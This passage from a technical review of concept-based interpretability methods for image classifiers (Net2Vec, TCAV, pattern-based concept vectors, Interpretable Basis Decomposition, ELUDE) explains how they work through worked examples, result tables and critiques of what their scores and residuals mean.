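The gain from combining units varies by network. Fong and Vedaldi also tested VGG16 and GoogLeNet, each trained on ImageNet and on scenes, and five self-supervised AlexNets. Combinations did 2 to 4 times as well as single units in the supervised networks and 5 to 6 times as well in the self-supervised ones, which suggests that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. Grid resolution also matters. GoogLeNet's last layer, with a 7 by 7 grid, did worse than VGG16's, with a 14 by 14 grid, but an earlier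 GoogLeNet layer with the finer grid did better than VGG16.

These ratios probably overstate how much better the combinations recognise a concept. A single unit marks only about 0.5% of positions, which limits its IoU for common concepts, while F units can mark up to F times as many, so some of the gain may come from covering more of the concept. The classification task avoids this problem because it has no threshold, and the combination still matched or beat the best unit for 88.1% of concepts at conv5.

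### How many units, and how many concepts per unit

For segmentation at conv5, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The figure for colours may again reflect the threshold, because the average colour covers 9% of all pixels and each unit covers only 0.5%, so covering a colour takes at least 18 units. The low figure for materials and parts is also doubtful, because performance fell when Fong and Vedaldi added more units, a sign that training had become unstable. For classification, most categories needed up to 50 of the 256 units and scenes needed about 15, which is close to the earlier counts by Agrawal and colleagues.

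These counts are the part of Net2Vec that bears on axis alignment. Rotating the axes would not affect a classifier that can use all 256 units, but it could change how many units a classifier needs. Fong and Vedaldi did not report counts for rotated axes, so it is unclear whether 50 is unusually few.

Net2Vec also counted how often the same unit was the best one for several concepts. About 15% of the units in conv1 were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Some sharing is unavoidable, since every concept is matched to a unit and conv1 has 10.7 segmentation concepts per unit. But the matches were also very uneven, and in most layers a substantial portion of the units was never the best for any concept. A shared unit may sometimes detect something for which Broden has no label. Unit 66 in conv5, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses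 and cows.

Combinations of units also work on more pictures than the best single unit does. For many pictures of dogs, the best unit has an IoU of exactly 0, often because none of its activations passes the threshold. Computing one IoU from the masks of the whole dataset hides these failures. Fong and Vedaldi sorted the pictures with non-zero scores by score and took one from each tenth. The combination gave sensible masks for most of these pictures, but the best unit did so only for those with the highest scores.

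The learned weights form a vector for each concept, so one can compare concepts by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) in segmentation, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) in classification. The two tasks give different directions for the same word because segmentation has to mark the pixels of the whole animal, while classification can rely on anything that tends to appear in pictures of dogs.

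### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues' method does not require pixel labels. An analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as striped textures, along with random pictures, records one layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept's side. In convolutional layers, Kim and colleagues treat every unit at every grid position as a separate coordinate, so the same unit can have different weights in different parts of the picture.

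The next step measures how the score of class k would change if the activations moved a little in this direction. If a is the activation vector of a picture and h_k computes the class score from it, the *directional derivative* is

S = ∇h_k(a) · v

where the gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, computes S for every picture of class k, and the TCAV score is the share of these pictures for which S is positive.

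For example, suppose a layer has two units. A bed raises unit 1 by 2 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, while bright light raises both units by 4. Two pictures with a bed, one dark and one bright, then give the activations (2, 0) and (6, 4), and two without a bed give (0, 0) and (4, 4). Unit 1 alone cannot separate the pictures with a bed from those without, because it responds more to the bright picture without a bed than to the dark one with a bed. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is 2 with a bed and 0 without. The boundary with the widest margin is the line where this difference equals 1, and the CAV is v = (0.71, −0.71).

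If the later layers compute the score for "bedroom" as h(a) = a₁ + 2·max(a₂ − 1, 0), the gradient of the score is (1, 0) when unit 2's activation, a₂, is below 1 and (1, 2) when it is above 1.

| Bedroom picture | Activations | Gradient of the score | Derivative S along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| second | (5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| third | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
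| fourth | (6, 3) | (1, 2) | −0.71 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score of "bed" for "bedroom" is 0.75. The score does not depend on the size of the derivatives, so it would still be 0.75 if the first three were a thousand times smaller.

Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, so a single score means little. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. Others compare the concept with random directions instead. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) trained 20 vectors to separate one random set of pictures from other random sets, then tested whether the concept's scores differed from those of the random vectors. This is safer because vectors trained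 on random pictures need not score 0.5 on average.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks trained on ImageNet. As expected, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. In a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, a sign of moderate disease scored high for the "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, so the TCAV scores pointed to a real error.

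They also built a test case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a written caption, which was wrong more often for some networks than for others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the image. All four relied mainly on the image for cabs, but their reliance varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. Fifty people who saw heatmaps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

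### A readable concept need not affect the prediction

Both methods allow any direction in activation space, not just the axis of a single unit, to represent a concept. They still depend on people to choose the concepts and supply labelled images. They also assume that each concept is linearly readable, meaning that a threshold on a weighted sum of activations is enough to detect it.

A classifier may be able to detect a concept in a layer's activations even if later layers don't use it. In a ResNet with 2,048 units in its last layer and 365 scene classes, the class weight vectors span at most 365 dimensions. The activations can therefore change along at least 1,683 independent directions without changing any class score. A concept could be perfectly detectable along one of these directions and have no effect on the prediction. Net2Vec doesn't show whether this is the case, because it doesn't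 use the class scores.

TCAV uses the class score, whose derivative is zero along a direction the classifier doesn't use. But a learned vector will almost never be exactly perpendicular to the gradient, and since TCAV counts only signs, a tiny accidental derivative counts as much as a large one. This is most obvious in the last layer. When only average pooling and a linear layer follow, the gradient is the same for every picture, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, as *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* notes. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces the large variance of TCAV scores to this all-or-nothing count. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that some of the variation also comes from the vectors, which depend on the random pictures and on chance in the classifier's training. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes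 that adjacent layers of the same network often give inconsistent scores for the same concept.

A classifier can also succeed by detecting something other than the concept, so high accuracy is weak evidence that its vector represents the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this with 148 Broden objects in a ResNet50. For "horse", for example, they trained a classifier and collected 50 pictures without a horse that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier with these pictures as the positive examples, so it never saw a horse labelled as one. Averaged over all objects, the second classifier was 74% accurate on the original concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects that often appear together,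 had a similarity of 0.44.

Pixel labels help with this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared ordinary concept activation vectors with vectors trained to match outlines, much as Net2Vec does. For "car", the ordinary vectors picked up roads, vegetation and buildings, while the vectors trained on outlines picked up shiny car parts. Some of the ordinary vectors for "building" relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a sign of open sky. This was much less common when each unit had the same weight at every position, as it does in Net2Vec.

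### The direction that detects a concept and the direction in which it varies

Even a classifier that detects the right concept can have a weight vector that points in the wrong direction for TCAV. In the example above, a bed changes the activations by (2, 0), so the concept varies along (1, 0). The CAV is (0.71, −0.71), 45 degrees away. Unit 2 contains no information about beds, but the classifier uses it to measure the light and subtract its effect from unit 1.

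Along (1, 0) the derivative is 1 for all four bedroom pictures, so the TCAV score should be 1 instead of 0.75. If all four pictures had been as bright as the last one, the CAV would have given a TCAV score of 0, although adding a bed would raise the bedroom score in every picture. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls a direction used to detect a concept, like the CAV, the decoding direction, and the direction along which the concept's signal lies, here (1, 0), the encoding direction. TCAV needs the encoding direction because it measures how the class score changes as the concept increases.

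Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose to estimate this direction directly. A classifier predicts the label from the activations; they reverse the regression and predict each unit's activation from the label t. The resulting *pattern-based* vector is

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

With yes-or-no labels, this is the average activation vector of the pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the example, it is (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0), which is the correct direction. Light cancels out because it is equally common in both groups.

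Pattern-based vectors also handle rescaling correctly. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten makes its entry in the pattern-based vector ten times larger and its entry in the gradient ten times smaller, so the product of the two, which is the unit's contribution to the directional derivative, stays the same. Pahde and colleagues prove that the unit's weight in an unregularised logistic classifier becomes ten times smaller instead, which makes its contribution a hundred times smaller. The derivative along the classifier's weights therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

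To measure the difference in real networks, they inserted artificial concepts into pictures and recorded how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets, pattern-based vectors were closer to this change than the weights of a support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier most often used for CAVs. This is not surprising, since a difference between averages is almost the same as an average change. The SVM was better at telling the pictures apart.

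A better test is whether the vectors are more useful. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on data with a misleading shortcut. The shortcut was either a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin dataset or extra brightness in 20% of one age group in a set of hand X-rays. They then retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the shortcut's vector. The table gives accuracy on test pictures that all contain the shortcut. The last column instead gives accuracy on clean pictures before and after correction with the pattern-based vector.

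| Network and data | Uncorrected | Corrected with SVM vector | Corrected with pattern-based vector | Clean pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin | 28% | 36% | 69% | 82%, 80% |
| ResNet18, skin | 54% | 59% | 73% | 84%, 76% |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin | 55% | 54% | 61% | 87%, 86% |
| VGG16, hands | 50% | 70% | 75% | 78%, 78% |
| ResNet18, hands | 48% | 73% | 67% | 76%, 75% |
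| EfficientNet-B0, hands | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79%, 74% |

The pattern-based vector did better in five of the six cases, sometimes by a wide margin, but in two of those five, results on clean pictures fell by 5 to 8 points. It made little difference for skin pictures with real band-aids. In a test on synthetic birds, where a single body part defines each class, pattern-based vectors gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible, as they should, for VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18. Classifier vectors did so only for ResNet18. *E-TCAV* (2026) has since adopted the pattern-based vector. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present.

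Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found much less difference between pattern-based and classifier vectors. In their ResNet50, the two had a surprisingly high cosine similarity, and the pictures illustrating them were usually indistinguishable. The researchers trained on only 100 pictures per concept in a space with far more than 100 dimensions, so the classifier may have had too little data to learn which distractions to subtract.

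Pattern-based vectors also fail when the distraction is correlated with the concept. If both bed pictures in the example were bright and both others dark, the difference between the averages would be (6, 4), which mostly represents brightness. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all examples from the same class, so that other features of the class cannot distinguish the two groups. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) trains several vectors together and adds a penalty when they are not perpendicular. The choice of pictures still matters with either method, and vectors for the same concept from different probe datasets can have low similarity.

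### Scores that do not add up

Neither method divides a prediction into parts. A TCAV score of 0.75 means three quarters of a class's pictures would score higher for that class with a little more of the concept. It doesn't show how much of a picture's score comes from the concept, and the TCAV scores of several concepts can add up to far more than 1. Net2Vec's weights describe how to find a concept in a layer and contain no information about class scores.

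To split a class weight vector into parts for several concepts, one has to choose the multiples of all the concept directions together and keep the part of the vector they don't account for. Measuring how much of the vector lies along each direction separately, as in the earlier example with "bed" alone, doesn't give parts that add up, because the directions overlap. In Net2Vec's classification task, the direction for "bedroom" has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "headboard", 0.85 with "bed" and 0.84 with "pillow", so these three must overlap heavily with each other, and adding their separate contributions would count the same evidence up to three times.

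## Interpretable Basis Decomposition explains a class by labelled directions, 2018

IBD deals with this overlap by fitting several concept directions to a class weight vector at the same time. Evidence that "bed", "headboard" and "pillow" have in common then enters the sum only once. For class k, the result is

w_k = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

where each q is the direction of a concept, each s is its coefficient, and r is the residual. The same split then applies to the score of any picture. Zhou and colleagues published the method in the same year as Net2Vec and also learned their directions from pixel labels. They describe concept activation vectors as concurrent work that uses one direction at a time, whereas IBD uses a set.

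### Learning the concept vectors

The candidate concepts come from Bau and colleagues' Broden dataset. Zhou and colleagues kept only objects and parts, because they wanted to explain high-level features, and dropped concepts with fewer than 10 pictures. This left 660 concepts and about 30,000 pictures for training and testing.

They ran the pictures through the network and shrank the outlines of each concept to the size of the last convolutional layer's grid. Every grid position then had an activation vector and a yes-or-no label for each concept. A position can show several concepts at once, such as a bed and a pillow, so they trained a separate logistic classifier for each one:

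p_c(a) = σ(w_c·a + b_c)

Here a is the activation vector at one position, and p_c is the estimated probability that concept c appears there.

Most concepts fill only a small part of the pictures, so a classifier that always output "no" would be right almost everywhere. To avoid training such a classifier, Zhou and colleagues fixed the ratio of positive to negative examples at 1 to 20. They also used five rounds of hard negative mining, which means training a classifier, finding negative examples that it gets wrong, and training again with more of those. For "bed", the hard negatives might be sofas and rugs. The mining affects the direction as well as the accuracy, since it favours units that distinguish beds from similar things.

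The length of w_c depends on the details of training, so the last step standardises it:

q_c = (w_c − w̄_c) / ‖w_c − w̄_c‖

The division gives every concept vector length 1. The paper does not define the subtracted term w̄_c, which could be the average of the vector's own entries or the average vector of all concepts. Subtracting either one changes the direction. If w_c is (3, 1) and w̄_c is the average of its entries, subtracting 2 from each gives (1, −1), so the second unit, which counted in favour of the concept, now counts against it. The change is much smaller in a layer with hundreds of units whose weights average close to zero. IBD also drops the bias b_c, which the classifier needs to decide whether the concept is present. A picture without the concept can therefore still have a positive activation along q_c.

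Zhou and colleagues measured the classifiers by mean average precision (mAP), which is 1 if every classifier ranks all examples of its concept above all other examples. For networks trained on 365 kinds of scene, mAP was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50. These numbers are hard to judge on their own because average precision depends on how common the concept is in the test data. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also found that many Broden concepts are harder to learn than the scene classes they help to explain.

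### Choosing the concepts for one class

If the concepts are already chosen, finding the coefficients is an ordinary least-squares problem. The coefficients that make the residual as short as possible are s = C⁺w_k, where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix C whose columns are the concept vectors. Applied to the whole dictionary, this formula would return 660 coefficients for every class, many of them negative. Zhou and colleagues wanted explanations that people could understand, so they limited each explanation to a small number of concepts and required every coefficient to be positive, because they consider the negation of a concept harder to understand than the concept itself.

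IBD builds the set greedily, one concept at a time, because there are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven concepts out of 660, too many to check. At each step it tries every remaining candidate, refits all the coefficients under the positivity rule, and keeps the candidate that leaves the shortest residual. Choosing seven concepts this way takes fewer than 5,000 fits, but it can miss the best set. The paper does not give a rule for when to stop.

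Suppose a layer has three units, the class "bedroom" has the weight vector w = (2, 2, 1), and the dictionary contains "pillow" with q₁ = (1, 0, 0) and "bed" with q₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Concepts used | Coefficient of "pillow" | Coefficient of "bed" | Residual | Squared length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | (2, 2, 1) | 9 |
| "pillow" | 2 | – | (0, 2, 1) | 5 |
| "bed" | – | 2.8 | (0.32, −0.24, 1) | 1.16 |
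| both | 0.5 | 2.5 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The greedy step selects "bed" first because it leaves a shorter residual than "pillow" does. Adding "pillow" then lowers the coefficient of "bed" from 2.8 to 2.5, because the two vectors overlap and "pillow" now accounts for some of the shared part. Neither concept vector has any weight on unit 3, so the class's weight on that unit remains as the residual.

### Dividing the score of a picture

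To explain a prediction, IBD multiplies each part of the weight vector by the picture's activation vector a. The score without the bias is

w_k·a = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a

Each term on the right is the contribution of one concept, except the last, which is the contribution of the residual. For a picture with a = (1, 1, 4), the bedroom score is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. "Pillow" contributes 0.5·1 = 0.5, "bed" contributes 2.5·1.4 = 3.5, and the residual contributes 4.

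The residual is 50% of this score, 33% of the length of the weight vector (1 out of 3) and 11% of its squared length (1 out of 9). Its share of the score changes from picture to picture. For a = (4, 1, 0), the score is 10, with 8 from "bed", 2 from "pillow" and nothing from the residual. If a part is negative, shares can exceed 100%. If the weight on unit 3 were −1, a picture with a = (1, 1, 2) would have a score of 2. The concepts would contribute 4, or 200% of the score, and the residual −2.

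Zhou and colleagues call the decomposition faithful to the network because the sum is always exact. But it would be just as exact with random vectors in place of the concept vectors, because the residual contains whatever they miss. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that "bed" is the right name for the part with that label.

IBD also computes a heatmap for each contribution, using the same method as CAM but with the vector s·q in place of w_k. The heatmaps for all the concepts and the residual add up to the CAM heatmap for the class. A concept that covers much of the picture can contribute at more positions, which may be why "wall" contributes 24.8% of the score for one living room, the largest share of any concept, followed by "sofa" with 9.3% and "table" with 6.25%. The residual in that example is 40.2%, and the remaining fifth or so comes from concepts that the figure does not show.

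Another example in the paper, a picture that the network classifies as a topiary garden, has this breakdown:

| Part | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

Hedges, sculptures and flowers belong in a topiary garden. "Tail" and "sheep" are more surprising, but topiary is often shaped like animals, so these directions may respond to a bush clipped to look like one. This is a reason to read the labels as names of directions rather than as a list of objects in the picture.

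### Networks with further layers, and two extreme cases

For networks on which CAM does not work, Zhou and colleagues replace the class weight vector with the averaged gradient from Grad-CAM and decompose it with the same greedy procedure. Since the gradient depends on the picture, each picture gets its own set of concepts, and no single list explains the class. The parts add up to the total of the Grad-CAM heatmap, which generally differs from the class score when the later layers are nonlinear. A share of 20% therefore means something different in VGG16, explained through Grad-CAM, than in a ResNet. To compare classes across all their networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with average pooling and retrained both networks, as the CAM study had done.

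Zhou and colleagues describe CAM and explanations based on Network Dissection as extreme cases of the same scheme. CAM makes no change of basis and displays the whole product of weights and activations as one map. This corresponds to a decomposition with an empty dictionary and everything in the residual. For Network Dissection, they treat each unit as a concept vector, so q₁ = (1, 0, 0), q₂ = (0, 1, 0) and so on, and give each vector the label that Network Dissection found for that unit.

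In the example with a = (1, 1, 4), the three units contribute 2, 2 and 4 points. There is no residual vector, because the units form a complete basis, but half of the score is still unexplained if unit 3 has no label or a poor one. The unit basis is the same for every class, whereas IBD chooses different concepts for a living room and an airport. The weights of single units can also be negative, which IBD does not allow for its concepts.

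### What the lists of concepts contain

The coefficients describe a class independently of any particular picture, so Zhou and colleagues used them to compare classes and networks. In ResNet18, several scene classes share the concept "cliff" but have different coefficients for it. For "shoe shop", all the networks they compared use "shoe", but the other important concepts differ. VGG16's include "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet's include "glass" and "check-in desk".

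The method's developers chose these examples. Randomly drawn classes give a better impression of typical results, and two later papers list IBD's strongest concepts for such classes in networks trained on the same 365 scenes. The first four rows below come from *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), and the last four from Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of overlooked factors.

| Class | Concepts with the largest coefficients |
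|---|---|
| jail cell | cage, toilet, grille door, vent, ticket window, water tank |
| indoor movie theater | silver screen, stage, television stand, barrels, TV monitor, seat |
| embassy | streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque, slats |
| science museum | case, wing, drawing, skeleton, video player, bell |
| bathroom | toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub, screen door |
| kitchen | work surface, stove, cabinet, refrigerator, doorframe |
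| physics laboratory | computer, machine, monitor device, bicycle, sewing machine |
| indoor store | shanties, patty, bookcase, shelf, cup |

Most of the lists are sensible, and a person could have written those for bathrooms and kitchens. A few entries are odd, such as the bicycle in the physics laboratory and the barrels in the movie theater. "Barrels" also appears in the list for "auditorium", which suggests the direction responds to something both rooms share, perhaps rows of rounded seats. Broden has no concept for many things that matter in a laboratory or a store, so the greedy search can only pick the nearest vector available and label the result with that vector's name.

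Zhou and colleagues also looked for individual pictures where the prediction was correct but the evidence for it was irrelevant. VGG16 and ResNet18 both correctly classified pictures of a crosswalk and a market, but VGG16's top concepts included "airplane" for the crosswalk and "sofa" for the market. ResNet18's concepts were more relevant. They take this to mean that VGG16 may sometimes predict correctly for the wrong reasons.

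Another picture shows people sitting around a table covered with playing cards, and the correct class is "recreation room". ResNet18 classified it as an art school, with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 classified it as a cafeteria, with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". These labels suggest how each error arose. Playing cards resemble drawings and maps, and a direction that responds to flat, printed things could lead to either mistake.

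The crosswalk case is harder to interpret. VGG16 may really use a feature of airplanes to recognise crosswalks, which would be a flaw in the network. Or its "airplane" vector may be a poor one that also responds to painted lines on tarmac, which would be a flaw in the explanation. The second possibility is more likely for VGG16 than it would be for ResNet18, because the concept classifiers are less accurate on VGG16. The paper contains no experiment that could distinguish the two, such as painting out the region that the "airplane" heatmap highlights or checking whether real airplanes raise the crosswalk score.

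### Two studies with human raters

Zhou and colleagues evaluated the explanations with workers on Mechanical Turk. In the first study, each worker saw a picture and two explanations of a network's decision, which could be correct or incorrect. One explanation came from IBD and the other from CAM, Grad-CAM or Network Dissection, and they were attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B". Each explanation had at most four heatmaps, drawn as masks over the top 20% of pixels, and a heatmap could have a concept label. The worker rated which robot was more reasonable on a five-point scale and left a comment. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 evaluations. On average, workers found IBD more reasonable than each alternative for every network in the study.

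The comparison with CAM and Grad-CAM is uneven because those methods give a single heatmap without a concept label, while IBD gives several labelled ones. Some workers liked the detail of the longer explanations, and others preferred the shorter ones. One called the CAM explanation "simpler and slightly more accurate". The comparison with Network Dissection is more informative because both methods give labelled heatmaps, but IBD labels learned directions while Network Dissection labels single units.

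The second study kept the explanation method the same and varied the network. Workers saw explanations of the same prediction from ResNet50 and from either AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirrored copy of ResNet50. With IBD, they could tell from a single picture that ResNet50 was more trustworthy than AlexNet, VGG16 or ResNet18, and they mostly rated the mirrored copy as equal. IBD did better than CAM on this task but only about as well as Grad-CAM or marginally better, so the labels added little over a good unlabelled heatmap.

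Both studies measure *plausibility*, which is how reasonable an explanation appears to a person, rather than *faithfulness*, which is how well it matches what the network computes. The workers knew the picture and the predicted class but nothing about the network's weights, so they could only judge whether the labels and regions fitted the scene. Their comments show that they did this. One preferred IBD for a locker room because it covered more of the things found in locker rooms, and another rejected the Network Dissection explanation because its features were not attributes of a locker room. A method that ignored the network and listed the typical contents of a locker room would have satisfied both workers.

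The two properties conflict when a network has a flaw. If VGG16 uses airplane features to recognise crosswalks, an explanation that includes "airplane" is faithful, but a worker should rate it as unreasonable. Workers in the first study would rate an explanation without "airplane" higher, even though it would conceal the flaw.

The second study comes closer to testing faithfulness, because an explanation that ignored the network could not distinguish ResNet50 from AlexNet. But ResNet50, the better network, also has better concept classifiers, with a mAP of 0.804 against AlexNet's 0.625. AlexNet's explanations may have looked worse because its "stove" and "door" vectors were less accurate, even if its decisions rested on equally good evidence. One worker who compared ResNet50 with ResNet18 preferred ResNet50 because its labels for doors and a work surface matched the picture more closely.

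### What positive coefficients and overlapping vectors cost

A class weight vector contains evidence against the class as well as for it. The sky, for example, is good evidence that a picture does not show a bedroom. IBD cannot give "sky" a negative coefficient, so this evidence goes into the residual even though Broden has a label for sky.

Suppose the dictionary in the worked example also had the concept "sky" with the vector (0, 0, −1), meaning unit 3 is less active when there is sky. A coefficient of −1 for "sky" would eliminate the residual, and the residual's 4 points would be attributed to the absence of sky. But the positivity rule would keep this coefficient at zero, leaving half the score unexplained. Ramaswamy and colleagues allow negative weights in ELUDE for this reason.

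The rule can also leave a residual when every feature the class uses has a positive link to some concept. Take a class with the weight vector (0, 2, 0) and the same vectors for "pillow" and "bed". The exact solution is 2.5 times "bed" minus 1.5 times "pillow", which means a bed without pillows. IBD can only use 1.6 times "bed", which leaves the residual (−0.96, 0.72, 0). This residual is 60% as long as the weight vector, even though the weight vector lies in the plane of the two concepts. A large residual therefore doesn't prove that the network uses features that have no labels, because it can also contain negative evidence and concepts that the search left out to keep the list short.

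Overlap affects the coefficients of the selected concepts. In the first example, "pillow" has a coefficient of 2 when it is the only concept in the dictionary and 0.5 when "bed" is there too, even though the network is the same. A coefficient thus measures what a concept adds to the others on the list. If two vectors are nearly identical, as those for "bed" and "headboard" might be, the search selects the slightly better one, and the other then adds almost nothing. If "headboard" is left out, headboards may still matter to the class, and a small change in the concept vectors could reverse the choice.

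Overlap also means that a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of adding the object to the picture. IBD's vectors come from classifiers, so they are decoding directions, and an object may change the activations along a different direction. If putting a bed into the room raised all three units by 1, the bedroom score would rise by 5 points, all because of the bed, but IBD would assign 3.5 of these to "bed", 0.5 to "pillow" and 1 to the residual.

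### A mean residual of 65.9%

Zhou and colleagues state two limits of their method. The first is that it can only find concepts in its dictionary. They measure how serious this is by the size of the residual. For scene classification with ResNet50, explanations from the 660 concepts have a mean residual of 65.9%. They conclude that most of the network's behaviour "remains orthogonal to the explained concepts".

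The paper does not make clear what the 65.9% is a percentage of. It introduces the figure as the magnitude of the residual, which suggests the length of r divided by the length of w_k. But it also attributes the residual to "explanations", which in its figures give shares of a picture's score. The README of the released code, CSAILVision's *IBD*, does not define the percentage either.

The conclusion depends on what the 65.9% measures. If the residual has 65.9% of the weight vector's length, it has only 43% of the squared length, and the concepts account for the other 57%. If 65.9% is already a share of the squared length, the residual has 81% of the length. If it is a share of the score, it can be compared with the 46% for the topiary garden and the 40% for the living room, and those two examples were better than average. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues cite 65.9% as the share of the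 network's neurons that IBD can explain, but in the original paper it is the part that IBD leaves unexplained.

None of these measures is determined by the network's predictions alone. Lengths also depend on the scale of the units. In the worked example, making unit 3's activations ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller would cut the residual's share of the weight vector's length from 33% to 3.5%. The residual's share of the score would still be 50%, so the score is the safer way to measure the residual here.

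But the share of the score has a similar weakness. A softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no probability. Subtracting (0, 0, 1) from all of them would turn the bedroom vector into (2, 2, 0) and remove its residual, while adding (0, 0, 1) would raise the residual's share of the score from 50% to 67%. In practice the choice between these equivalent versions is not quite arbitrary, because training often penalises large weights, which favours one of them. Still, a class score alone does not determine the decision. If "bed" contributes 3.5 points to both "bedroom" and "hotel room", it does not affect the choice between them, however large its share in either explanation.

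The paper does not include a comparison with random directions, which would help in judging the 65.9%. In the 2,048-unit last layer of ResNet50, a greedy search that picked seven out of 660 random directions would typically leave about 97% of a weight vector's squared length unexplained. If IBD used about as many concepts as in the topiary example, its labelled directions fit the classes far better than chance under either reading based on length. However, using all 660 random directions and allowing negative coefficients would leave only about 68% unexplained. The comparison therefore depends on how many concepts the average explanation used, which the paper does not report.

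The last layer of ResNet18 has 512 units, so 660 vectors can span its space. With enough independent vectors and no restriction on signs or on the length of the list, the residual would be zero for every class, regardless of the vectors' labels. A small residual is therefore informative only if the explanation is also short and the labels are accurate.

The second limit is that the residual might not approach zero even with a vast dictionary of concepts, because a network's decisions may depend on visual features that match no human concept. Broden has no labels for such features, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that identifying them may require new methods.

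## ELUDE adds a small unlabelled subspace to the labelled concepts, 2022

IBD leaves each class with its own residual, an unnamed full-length vector. ELUDE (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled DEcomposition) also splits a prediction into a labelled part and a remainder, but it confines the remainders of all classes to one small subspace. Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted this subspace to have few enough directions for people to inspect. For the labelled part, ELUDE takes its concepts from human labels rather than from directions in the network.

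### One objective for the concepts and one for the remainder

ELUDE needs a probe dataset in which every picture x has a list A(x) of yes-or-no labels, with 1 for each concept that is present and 0 for each one that is absent. The network assigns the picture to a class ŷ, and the layer before the last gives it an activation vector f(x). The first step finds a matrix of weights W_A that predicts ŷ from the labels alone:

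minimise over W_A: Σ CE(ŷ, W_Aᵀ A(x)) + λ‖W_A‖₁

The sum runs over the probe pictures. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the explanation gives a high probability to the class that the network predicted. The target is the network's prediction even when it is wrong, because the explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes too. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ. This penalty makes many weights exactly zero, which leaves each class with a short list of concepts.

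The second step keeps W_A fixed and adds a linear model on the activations:

minimise over U and V: Σ CE(ŷ, W_Aᵀ A(x) + Vᵀ U f(x))

Each of the r rows of U is a direction in activation space. The product U f(x) is a list of r numbers, which V converts into class scores. For a ResNet18 with 512 units, 16 classes and r = 8, U has 8 rows of 512 weights and V has 8 rows of 16 weights. The combined matrix UᵀV has rank at most 8, so the remainders of all 16 classes lie in the same eight-dimensional subspace.

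If both parts were trained together, the concepts could go unused, because with a high enough rank UᵀV could copy the network's last layer and W_A could be zero. Training W_A first prevents this. It also means that evidence found in both the labels and the activations is attributed to the labels. If the label "bed" and a direction in the activations both predict "bedroom", the label is used first, and the subspace only has to supply what is still missing.

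### Label agreement on scenes

Ramaswamy and colleagues evaluate an explanation by its *label agreement*, the share of pictures for which it predicts the same class as the network. They call this the fraction of the model explained. Their main test used a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They also grouped the scenes into 16 categories, such as "home/hotel" and "workplace", and into two, indoor and outdoor.

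The probe pictures came from ADE20k, one of the collections in Broden. ELUDE learned its explanations from 11,839 of these pictures, and another 3,947 served as the test set. For the two smaller tasks, the candidate concepts were the 112 objects and parts that appear in at least 150 of the training pictures.

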